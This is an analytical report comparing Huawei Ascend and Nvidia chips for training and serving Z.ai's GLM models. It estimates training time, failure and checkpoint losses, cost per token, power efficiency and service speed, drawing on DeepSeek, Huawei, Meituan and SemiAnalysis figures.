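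The faulty kernels included CUDA code, so the problem was not specific to Ascend. But moving to Ascend means replacing many custom kernels at once, and each replacement could introduce such a fault. A typical test checks whether a kernel's output is close to that of a trusted version, so a top-k kernel could pass and still make slightly different selections each time.

China Telecom checked part of its attention software by comparing two versions over eight steps on eight devices. The models' errors differed by at most 0.00053. That is a sensible first test, but it can't reveal faults that appear only after days of training or on thousands of chips.

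### How long would GLM-5's pre-training take?

By the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each token, GLM-5 needed about

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion = 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

The rule leaves out attention, which matters little for short texts. In the pre-training run that *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes, attention added about 2%. Only about 5% of GLM-5's training tokens came from the later stages that used texts of 32,000 tokens or more, so the rule should work fairly well for it.

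The results from Zuo and colleagues imply that a 910C's 8-bit peak is about 1,500 teraflops (one teraflop is 10¹² operations per second). Developers normally train at 16 bits, where the chip's peak should be about half that, or 750 teraflops. At 30% MFU, 10,000 chips would perform 2.25 × 10¹⁸ useful operations per second and finish the training run in 35 days.

The answer depends heavily on the MFU, and Huawei has reported a wide range. Huawei raised the MFU for Pangu Ultra MoE from 18.9% on about 4,000 accelerators to 30.0% on about 6,000. Less than a month after announcing that gain, it reported 41% on a cluster of 10,000, according to 环球网, a Chinese news site. The highest figure is for *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a dense model with 135 billion parameters, whose MFU rose from 43% to over 52% on 8,192 accelerators, according to BestHub's *Huawei Pangu Ultra*. A dense model is easier to train efficiently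 because it has no experts to send tokens to.

| MFU | Days for GLM-5 on 10,000 910Cs | Closest result from Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 53 | Pangu Ultra MoE before tuning |
| 30% | 35 | Pangu Ultra MoE after tuning |
| 40% | 26 | Huawei's later result on 10,000 accelerators |
| 50% | 21 | Pangu Ultra, a dense model |

However, Huawei's MFU figures don't seem to follow the six-operations rule. Pangu Ultra MoE has 39 billion active parameters, almost the same as GLM-5, and Huawei trained it at 1.46 million tokens per second. By the rule, each of the 6,000 accelerators did 57 teraflops of useful work. Huawei's paper simulates the Ascend 910B, which peaks at about 400 teraflops, so the MFU would be about 14%, less than half of what Huawei reported. Huawei may have counted attention and other work that the rule omits, or used a lower peak speed.

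Using the measured throughput avoids this problem. At 1.46 million tokens per second, processing 28.5 trillion tokens would take 226 days. A cluster of 10,000 910Cs contains 20,000 dies like the 910B, so it would need about 68 days if speed scaled in proportion to the number of dies. That would fall to about 50 days if Huawei's later improvement from 30% to 41% carried over in full.

The estimate of 50 to 68 days is probably better than the 35-day one because it comes from a real run of a similar model. The newer 910C systems' faster networks could shorten training, but GLM-5's extra layers and the larger cluster could lengthen it. GLM-5.5 needs about four times as much computation as GLM-5 if it keeps the same proportions. Training it would then take 200 to 270 days on one 10,000-chip cluster, or at least two months on three.

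The Ascend 950DT will speed up training only if developers can train at lower precision. Its fastest version reaches 547 teraflops at 16 bits and 1,034 at 8 bits, according to Glenn Lockwood's online reference on Huawei's chips. At 30% MFU, 10,000 of them would take 48 days to train GLM-5 at 16 bits, longer than the same number of 910Cs would take. At 8 bits, they would take just under 26 days.

MFU is also a poor way to compare different makers' chips, because their peak speeds differ. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21% for pre-training on Nvidia's B300, below most of Huawei's numbers. But a B300 has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 teraflops, so at 21% it does about 470 teraflops of useful work, while a 910C at 30% does 225.

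### How often would a run stop?

Large clusters fail often because they have so many parts. Meta's 2024 paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 Nvidia H100s, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a 10,000-chip cluster would be interrupted about every five hours.

After a failure, the run resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the parameters and the optimizer's data. Saving too rarely means repeating a lot of work after each failure, and saving too often wastes time on the saving itself. If C is the time it takes to save a checkpoint, T is the time between checkpoints and F is the average time between failures, the share of time lost is about

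C/T + T/(2F).

The first term is the time spent saving. The second is the repeated work, since a failure comes on average halfway between two checkpoints. The total is smallest when

T = √(2CF),

and the share lost is then √(2C/F).

A GLM-5 checkpoint would be about 6 terabytes, at 8 bytes per parameter for the precise copy and the momentum. Storage that can write 100 gigabytes per second would save it in one minute. Training loses less time if each chip first copies its part to the server's ordinary memory and training continues while the server writes it to disk. The table assumes that a failure happens every five hours and that it takes 15 minutes to find the fault, replace the server and restart.

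| Pause to save a checkpoint | Best time between checkpoints | Time lost to saving and repeated work | Time lost including restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 10 minutes | 3% | 8% |
| 1 minute | 24 minutes | 8% | 13% |
| 5 minutes | 55 minutes | 18% | 23% |

With one-minute checkpoints, the 35-day run would take about 40 days. Meta lost less than 10% of its training time. In the run on B300s, the slow steps after restarts by themselves reduced the average MFU from 21% to 18%, a loss of about one-seventh.

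Ascend chips may fail more or less often than Meta's H100s. If they failed twice as often, a training run with one-minute checkpoints and 15-minute restarts would lose about 21% of its time. Yu's repeated device faults on Ascend are a warning sign, but 16 devices running a model are too small a sample to predict failures in a training run on thousands.

Larger clusters also need faster recovery. At Meta's failure rate, a 50,000-chip cluster would have a failure about once an hour, and a 15-minute restart each time would waste a quarter of the cluster's time.

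If a server that generates attempts fails during reinforcement learning, Z.ai's system sends its requests to other servers and the run continues. Z.ai's description of this method covers only these servers and gives no failure rate or uptime. A failure among the chips that update the parameters would still interrupt training.

### What Chinese clusters have achieved

Three companies have published the most about training on thousands of Chinese chips.

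| Model | Accelerators | Parameters (active) | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra | 8,192 Ascend | 135 billion (all) | Over 52% MFU |
| Huawei's Pangu Ultra MoE | About 6,000 Ascend | 718 billion (39 billion) | 30% MFU; 1.46 million tokens per second |
| China Telecom's Xing4.1-Preview | 8,192 Ascend 910C | 285 billion (17 billion) | Step times from a smaller test |
| Meituan's LongCat-2.0 | More than 50,000, maker not named | 1.6 trillion (48 billion) | "Millions of accelerator-days" |

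China Telecom's run is the best match for a 10,000-chip Z.ai cluster because it used 910Cs and its model has the same kind of sparse attention as GLM-5. 第一财经's *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026), which relays Huawei's account, also gives 8,192 accelerators and adds that they were in Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD systems. Chi and Xu report that China Telecom livestreamed the cluster's status for three days in late November. The livestream makes it very likely that the cluster exists and was working, but three days is too short to judge its reliability.

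*TeleChat to Xing4* gives no MFU or failure count for the full run. Its timings come from the 1,024-accelerator test, in which each step processed 16 texts of 262,144 tokens. Besides dropping the pipeline and changing Muon, China Telecom shortened the steps in two other ways. Storing the results of slow operations instead of recomputing them cut the time per step from 28.9 to 26.9 seconds, and running the indexer's backward pass earlier cut it from 28.9 to 24.5 seconds. China Telecom measured each change separately, so the total saving could be smaller than their sum.

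Even at 24.5 seconds, the test processed only about 171,000 tokens per second. By the six-operations rule, each accelerator did about 17 teraflops of useful work, or 2% of a 910C's peak. The rule fits poorly here because the texts were so long that the indexer and sparse attention took 64% of the computing time in one layer's forward pass. The result still shows how much computing it takes to train on very long texts, even with sparse attention. Texts of about 200,000 tokens made up only a tiny part of GLM-5's training.

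Meituan, a company best known for food delivery, trained the largest of these models. Its cluster had more than 50,000 Chinese accelerators and processed over 35 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia*. xyzlabs's *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* points out that other reports are vaguer about the number. Meituan has not named the chip, but outsiders think it was the 910C because details such as 64 gigabytes of memory per die match.

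Memory was the main bottleneck, according to TechRadar, because each accelerator had much less than Nvidia's H800, which has 80 gigabytes. A complete 910C has 128 gigabytes, so if Meituan used 910Cs, it was probably counting each die as an accelerator, and the cluster would have had about 25,000 complete chips.

Meituan reports in the *LongCat-2.0* model card that pre-training took "millions of accelerator-days", which allows a rough estimate of efficiency. By the six-operations rule, the model needed about 10²⁵ operations. Dies half as fast as a 910C would need 310,000 accelerator-days at full speed. If "millions" means at least two million, the MFU was at most 16%, and the run took at least 40 days on 50,000 accelerators. The true MFU could be higher if Meituan included test runs in its total, or if training on million-token texts took much of the time.

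This estimate is close to the 14% that the same rule gives for Pangu Ultra MoE. The results for these two large mixture-of-experts models, from different companies, suggest that Chinese clusters have been using about one-seventh of their peak speed for useful work, by a strict count. This rough evidence supports the longer estimate for GLM-5.

Meituan also reports no rollbacks and no unrecoverable loss spikes. A loss spike is a sudden jump in the model's error, and a rollback usually means returning to an earlier checkpoint to get past one. The claim is good evidence that the chips calculated accurately enough for a long run. It probably doesn't cover chip failures, since some are almost inevitable with 50,000 accelerators.

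Other companies have published less. According to Chi and Xu, ByteDance has confirmed that it pre-trained its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips. *Pangu Pro MoE* (2025) reports that Huawei's methods also worked on a smaller mixture-of-experts model, raising the MFU by 35% relative to the earlier version.

### Why did DeepSeek's attempt fail?

In August 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and planned to use Huawei's for inference. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources.

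The chips are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Huawei published its papers on Pangu Ultra and Pangu Ultra MoE in April and May 2025, so large Ascend clusters could already train such models around the time of DeepSeek's attempt. But Huawei had the advantage of controlling the chips, the network and the software, so its own staff could fix kernels that failed.

Huawei also designed its model for the hardware, simulating about 10,000 configurations before choosing one. China Telecom chose its model's shape to suit the 910C. DeepSeek had designed its earlier models around Nvidia's H800. If R2 was similar, DeepSeek would have had to rewrite many custom kernels, and the model would still have suited the chips poorly. Whether the model was designed for the chips is probably the most important difference, though the Financial Times did not give a technical cause.

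The type of training may also have mattered. R2 was meant to follow R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained with reinforcement learning. GLM-5's top-k problem shows that small differences between kernels can ruin reinforcement learning without harming other uses of the model.

DeepSeek also had Nvidia chips, and a company with enough of them has little reason to spend months fixing a slow Ascend run. A company without them may accept an MFU of 15% and use more chips. Companies also tend to announce successful runs but not failed ones, so there may have been other failures like DeepSeek's.

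The software has since improved. By July 2026, a group that included Huawei had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. The group updated all of the model's parameters, so Ascend can now handle training on a DeepSeek design. But the group started from a finished model, and 1,000 chips is only a tenth of a 10,000-chip run.

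Z.ai shares some of DeepSeek's disadvantages. It doesn't make its own chips, and it built GLM-5 with custom kernels and a sparse attention design that is sensitive to small errors. But it has more reason to persist, since the export rules leave it fewer alternatives. It also began with an easier task, training the 16-billion-parameter GLM-Image on Ascend before attempting anything the size of GLM-5.5.

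## How do Chinese chips compare with Nvidia's in the cost, speed and power of serving GLM?

Z.ai claims that Chinese chips serve GLM-5.3-Flash about as cheaply as Nvidia's, but it has not published the numbers needed to check this. The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, whose newer Huawei chips each do about 37% as much work as a rival chip, probably Nvidia's B200. At that ratio, Chinese chips can match Nvidia's cost per token inside China, where Nvidia chips are expensive, but they cost more per token than Nvidia chips cost a large American cloud company. They also use roughly three times as much electricity for the same work.

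### What Z.ai claimed

After the Ox Alpha test in August, Z.ai said its hardware efficiency and cost per token had become "comparable to mainstream Nvidia graphics processing units at the cluster level", in Yicai Global's paraphrase. All About Industries translates "mainstream" as "standard". Z.ai probably compared whole clusters, so many slow chips could match a smaller number of fast ones.

| Needed to test the claim | What Z.ai has disclosed |
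|---|---|
| Maker and model of the chip | Nothing |
| Number of chips | "Tens of thousands", or 100,000 according to reporters |
| Cost of a chip per hour | Nothing |
| Tokens per second per chip, at a stated speed per user | Nothing |
| How busy the chips were | Nothing direct; traffic was about a tenth of the announced capacity |
| Power | Nothing |
| Nvidia chip used for comparison | "Mainstream" |

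Z.ai also doesn't define "hardware efficiency". It could mean tokens per chip, tokens per watt, or the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. The last is the easiest to match, because even a slow chip can use a large share of its peak.

### Throughput in the August test

Ox Alpha processed about 62 trillion tokens in roughly six days, or about 120 million per second. Each chip would have handled about 1,200 tokens per second if 100,000 chips shared the traffic, or about 4,000 if 30,000 did.

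These figures combine cheap cached input, more expensive new input, and output, which costs the most. Artificial Analysis' *Zai*, a page of independent tests of Z.ai's services, gives a cache hit rate of 98% for GLM-5.3-Flash in long, multi-step sessions. The firm's *GLM-5.3-Flash* page shows about 1.3 output tokens for every 100 input tokens. The table applies this mix to the August traffic, which may have had a different one.

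| Tokens per second per chip | With 100,000 chips | With 30,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,160 | 3,860 |
| New input | 24 | 79 |
| Output | 15 | 50 |
| Total | 1,200 | 4,000 |
| Announced capacity, all tokens | 11,600 | 38,600 |

The total could also be too high. OpenCode users can reach models through OpenRouter, so both platforms may have counted some of the same requests. If OpenCode's count included all of OpenRouter's traffic, the true total would be about 39 trillion tokens, or 750 per second for each of 100,000 chips.

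Traffic also reflects only demand, and the chips could probably have handled far more. At Z.ai's prices outside China, with an 80% discount for cached input, the August traffic would have earned about $0.17 per chip-hour if users had paid for it. Electricity alone for an Ascend 910C and its share of cooling would have cost about $0.13 to $0.16 per hour, assuming 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Z.ai's comparison is therefore probably based on much busier chips.

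### DeepSeek's measurements on Huawei chips

DeepSeek published much better data with its Ascend code on 1 December. It measured V4.1 Flash on Huawei's 950DT and compared the 950DT with an unnamed rival chip. 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek揭秘！昇腾每卡每小时挣118元*, infers that the rival is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's code lists chips of that generation as its Nvidia hardware. DeepSeek's attention kernels also run about a third as fast on the Ascend 950 as on the B200, which is similar to the difference in the new table.

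| Measurement | Ascend 950DT | Share of the rival's result |
|---|---|---|
| New input per chip | 26,000 tokens per second | 33% |
| Output per chip, all users together | – | 42% |
| Output for one user, at light load | 332 tokens per second | 94% |
| Revenue per chip-hour, at 80% load | 118 yuan | 37% |

The output figures, from 中财网's *DeepSeek昇腾推理规模化落地 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026), show why single-user speed is a poor guide to cost. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* reports that the 950DT is 7% behind its rival with 8 users but 64% behind with 256. Arithmetic speed matters more at heavy load, and the 950DT has only 17.9% of its rival's.

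The same thing happens with Nvidia's own chips. In LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), a server of H20s, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market, produced 271 tokens per second for a single user, while the much faster B300 reached 384.

The revenue figure is the most useful one for comparing costs. DeepSeek calculated it from its off-peak prices (财新网, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾平台生产级推理代码 每卡每小时收入118元*, 2026). A token sells for the same price whichever chip processes it, so the 37% ratio measures the chips' relative output, weighted by token price. A simple token count would be misleading because caching lets a fully loaded chip process 35.7 times as much input but raises its revenue only from 94 to 159 yuan an hour (大G看科技, *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通*, 2026).

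大G看科技 concludes from the ratio that the 950DT is worth using if its total cost is less than 37.1% of the rival's. However, DeepSeek's data cover only two hours of traffic, one model and one type of Huawei machine, and the 80% load is an assumption.

The results also apply better to Z.ai's future clusters than to its August cluster. The 950DT was not yet due in August, so most of Z.ai's chips then were probably older or from other makers. DeepSeek has also put a lot of work into its Ascend kernels, and GLM-5.3-Flash needs different kernels for its linear attention.

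### Older chips

Huawei's 910C looks much better when compared with the H20. Zuo and colleagues, who work at Huawei and the hosting company SiliconFlow, tested the 910C with DeepSeek-R1 and prompts of about 4,000 tokens. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) reports a test of the H20 with the same model and prompt length. The H20 figures below are the published results for an eight-chip server, divided by eight.

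| Tokens per second per chip | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 6,688 | about 2,060 |
| Decode | 1,943 | about 710 |

The 910C was about three times as fast in both phases. The comparison is rough because Huawei spread decode over 160 chips while LMSYS used 16, and the two tests may have aimed for different speeds per user. But if Z.ai's "mainstream" GPU was the H20, which was common in China, a cluster of 910Cs could easily match it.

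Zuo and colleagues also report that the 910C processed more tokens per unit of peak arithmetic speed than Nvidia's H100 and H800 did in published results. Z.ai may mean something similar by "hardware efficiency". But the H100's peak 8-bit speed is about a third higher than the 910C's, so at equal efficiency it would still process about a third more tokens.

### What GLM-5.3 costs on Nvidia chips

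SemiAnalysis measures the cost of serving GLM-5.3 by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents. Its *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar* estimates that a GB300 costs a large cloud company $2.31 an hour to own and run, and a companion page gives $2.26 for the B300. Dividing the hourly cost by the cost per token gives the throughput.

| Chip | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens | Tokens per second per chip |
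|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 | 139 | $0.043 | 14,900 |
| GB300 | 192 | $0.071 | 9,000 |
| GB300 | 245 | $0.101 | 6,400 |
| B300 | 168 | $0.083 | 7,600 |
| B300 | 211 | $0.117 | 5,400 |

These totals are also mostly cached input. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes an earlier test of GLM-5 with fixed prompts, in which a GB300 processed only about 240 tokens per second at a similar speed per user. Better software and larger batches explain some of the increase to 14,900, but most of it must come from caching.

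Ox Alpha's traffic also came largely from programming tools, so its totals are roughly comparable with these. GLM-5.3 has 2.2 times as many active parameters as GLM-5.3-Flash, and Z.ai's Coding Plan treats it as three times as expensive to run. A GB300 should therefore process about 33,000 to 45,000 tokens per second with the smaller model. If Z.ai had 100,000 chips and could really serve 100 trillion tokens a day, one GB300 would process as many tokens as three or four of them. Z.ai's chips would then have to cost at most $0.60 to $0.80 an hour each to match the GB300's cost per token.

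If there are 30,000 chips, each would have to match a GB300 to reach the same announced capacity. That is hard to believe of any Chinese chip available in August, so either the larger number of chips is right or the capacity was exaggerated.

SemiAnalysis could provide a better comparison. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) promised to run the same tests on Huawei chips and on Nvidia's H200 and B200, though with a DeepSeek model rather than GLM.

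### Tokens per watt

Critics of Z.ai's claim point mainly to power. *What GLM-5.3 Flash running on Chinese hardware actually means* estimates that Chinese chips produce about a fifth as many tokens per watt as Nvidia's newest ones. The essay reaches this number in four steps:

1. It assumes that Z.ai uses Huawei's 910C, since Z.ai named no chipmaker.
2. It compares the 910C, at about 600 watts, with Nvidia's Rubin, at about 2,000. Rubin is roughly ten times as fast but uses only about three times as much power.
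3. From the specifications, it puts Rubin's advantage per watt at two to three times, for both arithmetic and memory bandwidth.
4. It raises this to five times because the 910C has less memory and less mature software, and because a cluster of many slow chips needs more networking and cooling.

The third step works for bandwidth, where the essay's figures give a ratio of 2.2. For arithmetic the ratio is 6.6, but that compares Rubin's 4-bit speed with the 910C's 8-bit speed. If Rubin is half as fast at 8 bits, the ratio is 3.3. The fourth step is a judgment, and the essay presents it as one. That step also assumes the 910C has 96 gigabytes of memory, while Tom's Hardware gives 128, so it may exaggerate the memory problem.

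DeepSeek's measurements allow an estimate of work per watt if the unnamed rival is a B200. The 950DT does 37% as much work as the rival. Shan and colleagues put a B200's share of a data center's power at 2.17 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and the figures for Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia imply 2.1 to 2.7 kilowatts for a 950DT. The B200 would therefore do 2.6 to 3.4 times as much work per watt.

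This estimate is compatible with the essay's. The B200 is older than Rubin and the 950DT is newer than the 910C, so the difference between the B200 and the 950DT should be smaller.

Software can change these numbers quickly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's throughput on the B200 rose from 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens per second per megawatt in about six weeks, with no change in hardware. Z.ai's August traffic comes to 570,000 to 700,000 tokens per second per megawatt, assuming 100,000 910Cs at full power. That figure can't be compared directly with the B200's, because most of the tokens were cached and the model is much smaller.

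### When could the costs be equal?

A chip that needs three times the power can still produce cheap tokens, because electricity is a small part of the cost. The essay estimates that electricity makes up 10–20% of the total for a typical GPU cluster and argues that a fivefold increase in electricity cost would raise that share to about half. If the other costs stayed the same, the total cost per token would rise by 40–80%. A low enough chip price could offset that increase.

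Rental prices allow a rough cost comparison. According to a second report from 中财网, a 950DT server rents for 90,000 yuan a month in China and a B200 server for 335,000. The report is a weak source because it lists DeepSeek's revenue of 118 yuan as a cost. It also doesn't give the number of chips in each server, so the table assumes eight in both, along with 730 hours in a month.

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B200 |
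|---|---|---|
| Rent per chip-hour | 15.4 yuan | 57.4 yuan |
| Relative output | 0.37 | 1 |
| Rent for the same output | 41.5 yuan | 57.4 yuan |

On these assumptions, the Ascend 950DT is about 28% cheaper per token than the B200 if both chips are equally busy. If the B200s run at 80% of their capacity, the 950DTs must run at 58% or more to stay cheaper. Electricity makes little difference, because a 950DT uses only 1.1 to 1.4 yuan of it per hour at 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour.

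The result reverses outside China. The 950DT's rent of 15.4 yuan is about $2.30, almost exactly what SemiAnalysis estimates a large cloud company pays to own and run a B300 or GB300. Those chips are at least as fast as a B200, so the 950DT would cost at least 2.7 times as much per token. Rent includes the owner's profit, so the comparison is somewhat unfair to Huawei, but a normal profit margin could not explain such a large difference.

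Z.ai's claim is therefore plausible if the company compared its costs with what it would pay for Nvidia chips in China, where export controls make them scarce and expensive. The claim is probably false if the comparison is with an American competitor's costs.

A low chip price does not guarantee a low cost per token, however. In SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*, Nvidia's chips served GLM-5.3 for as little as a fifth of the cost of AMD's at 150 tokens per second for each user. AMD's chips would have cost more per token even if the hardware had been free, because they produced too few tokens to cover hosting and power. SemiAnalysis blamed AMD's software. Another SemiAnalysis page shows Nvidia's GB300 only 32% cheaper than AMD's MI355X at 136 tokens per second. The two results may use different serving engines, but the gap between them suggests that a chip's cost per token depends heavily on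 its software.

### How fast are Z.ai's services?

Z.ai's own services are slow. Artificial Analysis measured GLM-5.3-Flash at 52 tokens per second. An average task in its tests took 42.7 minutes, compared with a median of 13.8 minutes for similar models. Telnyx, an American company that hosts the same model, reported a typical speed of 196 tokens per second on its own service in September.

The true gap is probably smaller than reported, because Telnyx was testing its own product and Artificial Analysis includes the wait for the first token when it calculates speed. Telnyx also doesn't identify its chips in its published results.

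Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compares 28 GLM-5.3 services from 24 companies. The fastest takes 5.6 minutes per task and the slowest 26.7. Z.ai's takes 25.1, and only two are slower. Bitdeer AI's takes 6.6 minutes and costs $2.22 per task, less than half of Z.ai's $5.01. Artificial Analysis doesn't list the companies' chips. Most of the companies probably use Nvidia's, though SambaNova, for one, makes its own.

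This is weak evidence about Chinese chips, because Z.ai has not stated which chips run GLM-5.3. An operator can also choose slower service, since larger batches produce more tokens per chip but make each user wait longer. In one example from SemiAnalysis, raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens per second cut a GPU's total output from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Similarly, decode output on Huawei's 910C fell from 1,943 to 538 tokens per second when Zuo and colleagues lowered the time allowed per token from 50 to 15 milliseconds.

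Z.ai may therefore have reached a low cost per token by serving users slowly. A fair comparison would hold the speed per user constant, and Z.ai doesn't say whether its comparison did.

Chinese chips can also be fast. DeepSeek's users each received 138 tokens per second on the 950DT in normal operation, more than twice the speed of GLM-5.3-Flash at Z.ai. The difference could come from the chips, the model, the software or the batch size.

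Z.ai apparently chose Nvidia GPUs for its fastest service, GLM-5.1-HighSpeed. According to SemiAnalysis, the service uses TileRT, a decode engine for Nvidia GPUs. TileRT runs the whole decode process as one continuous kernel, which removes the delays between separate kernels. It reached up to 500 tokens per second with GLM-5 on a server of eight B200s, but the server could handle only one request at a time. SemiAnalysis also writes that Z.ai set up the service on hardware it was already using, which is strong evidence that Z.ai still served some GLM traffic on Nvidia chips in August 2026.

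### Reliability

Z.ai does not appear to have published an uptime record for its GLM services or for the Chinese cluster. The nearest substitute is Artificial Analysis's error rate, which counts errors, timeouts and requests refused because of usage limits. The rate was 0.0% for all four Z.ai models tested, including GLM-5.3-Flash. Other companies' versions of GLM-5.3 had rates from 0.0% to 18.9%.

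This is a good sign for users, but it doesn't show that the chips rarely fail. In a large cluster, when one group of chips fails, others can take over, so users may notice only a delay. Yu's single machine had no such backup. The tests also use far fewer requests than a service receives in a day, and could easily miss a short outage.

Delays are harder to compare. Artificial Analysis measured 89 seconds before the first token of GLM-5.3-Flash's answer, including the time the model spends reasoning. DeepSeek's figures for the 950DT cover only the wait for the first token of any kind. In one of them, that wait was at most 459 milliseconds for 90% of requests. Z.ai has not published an equivalent figure.
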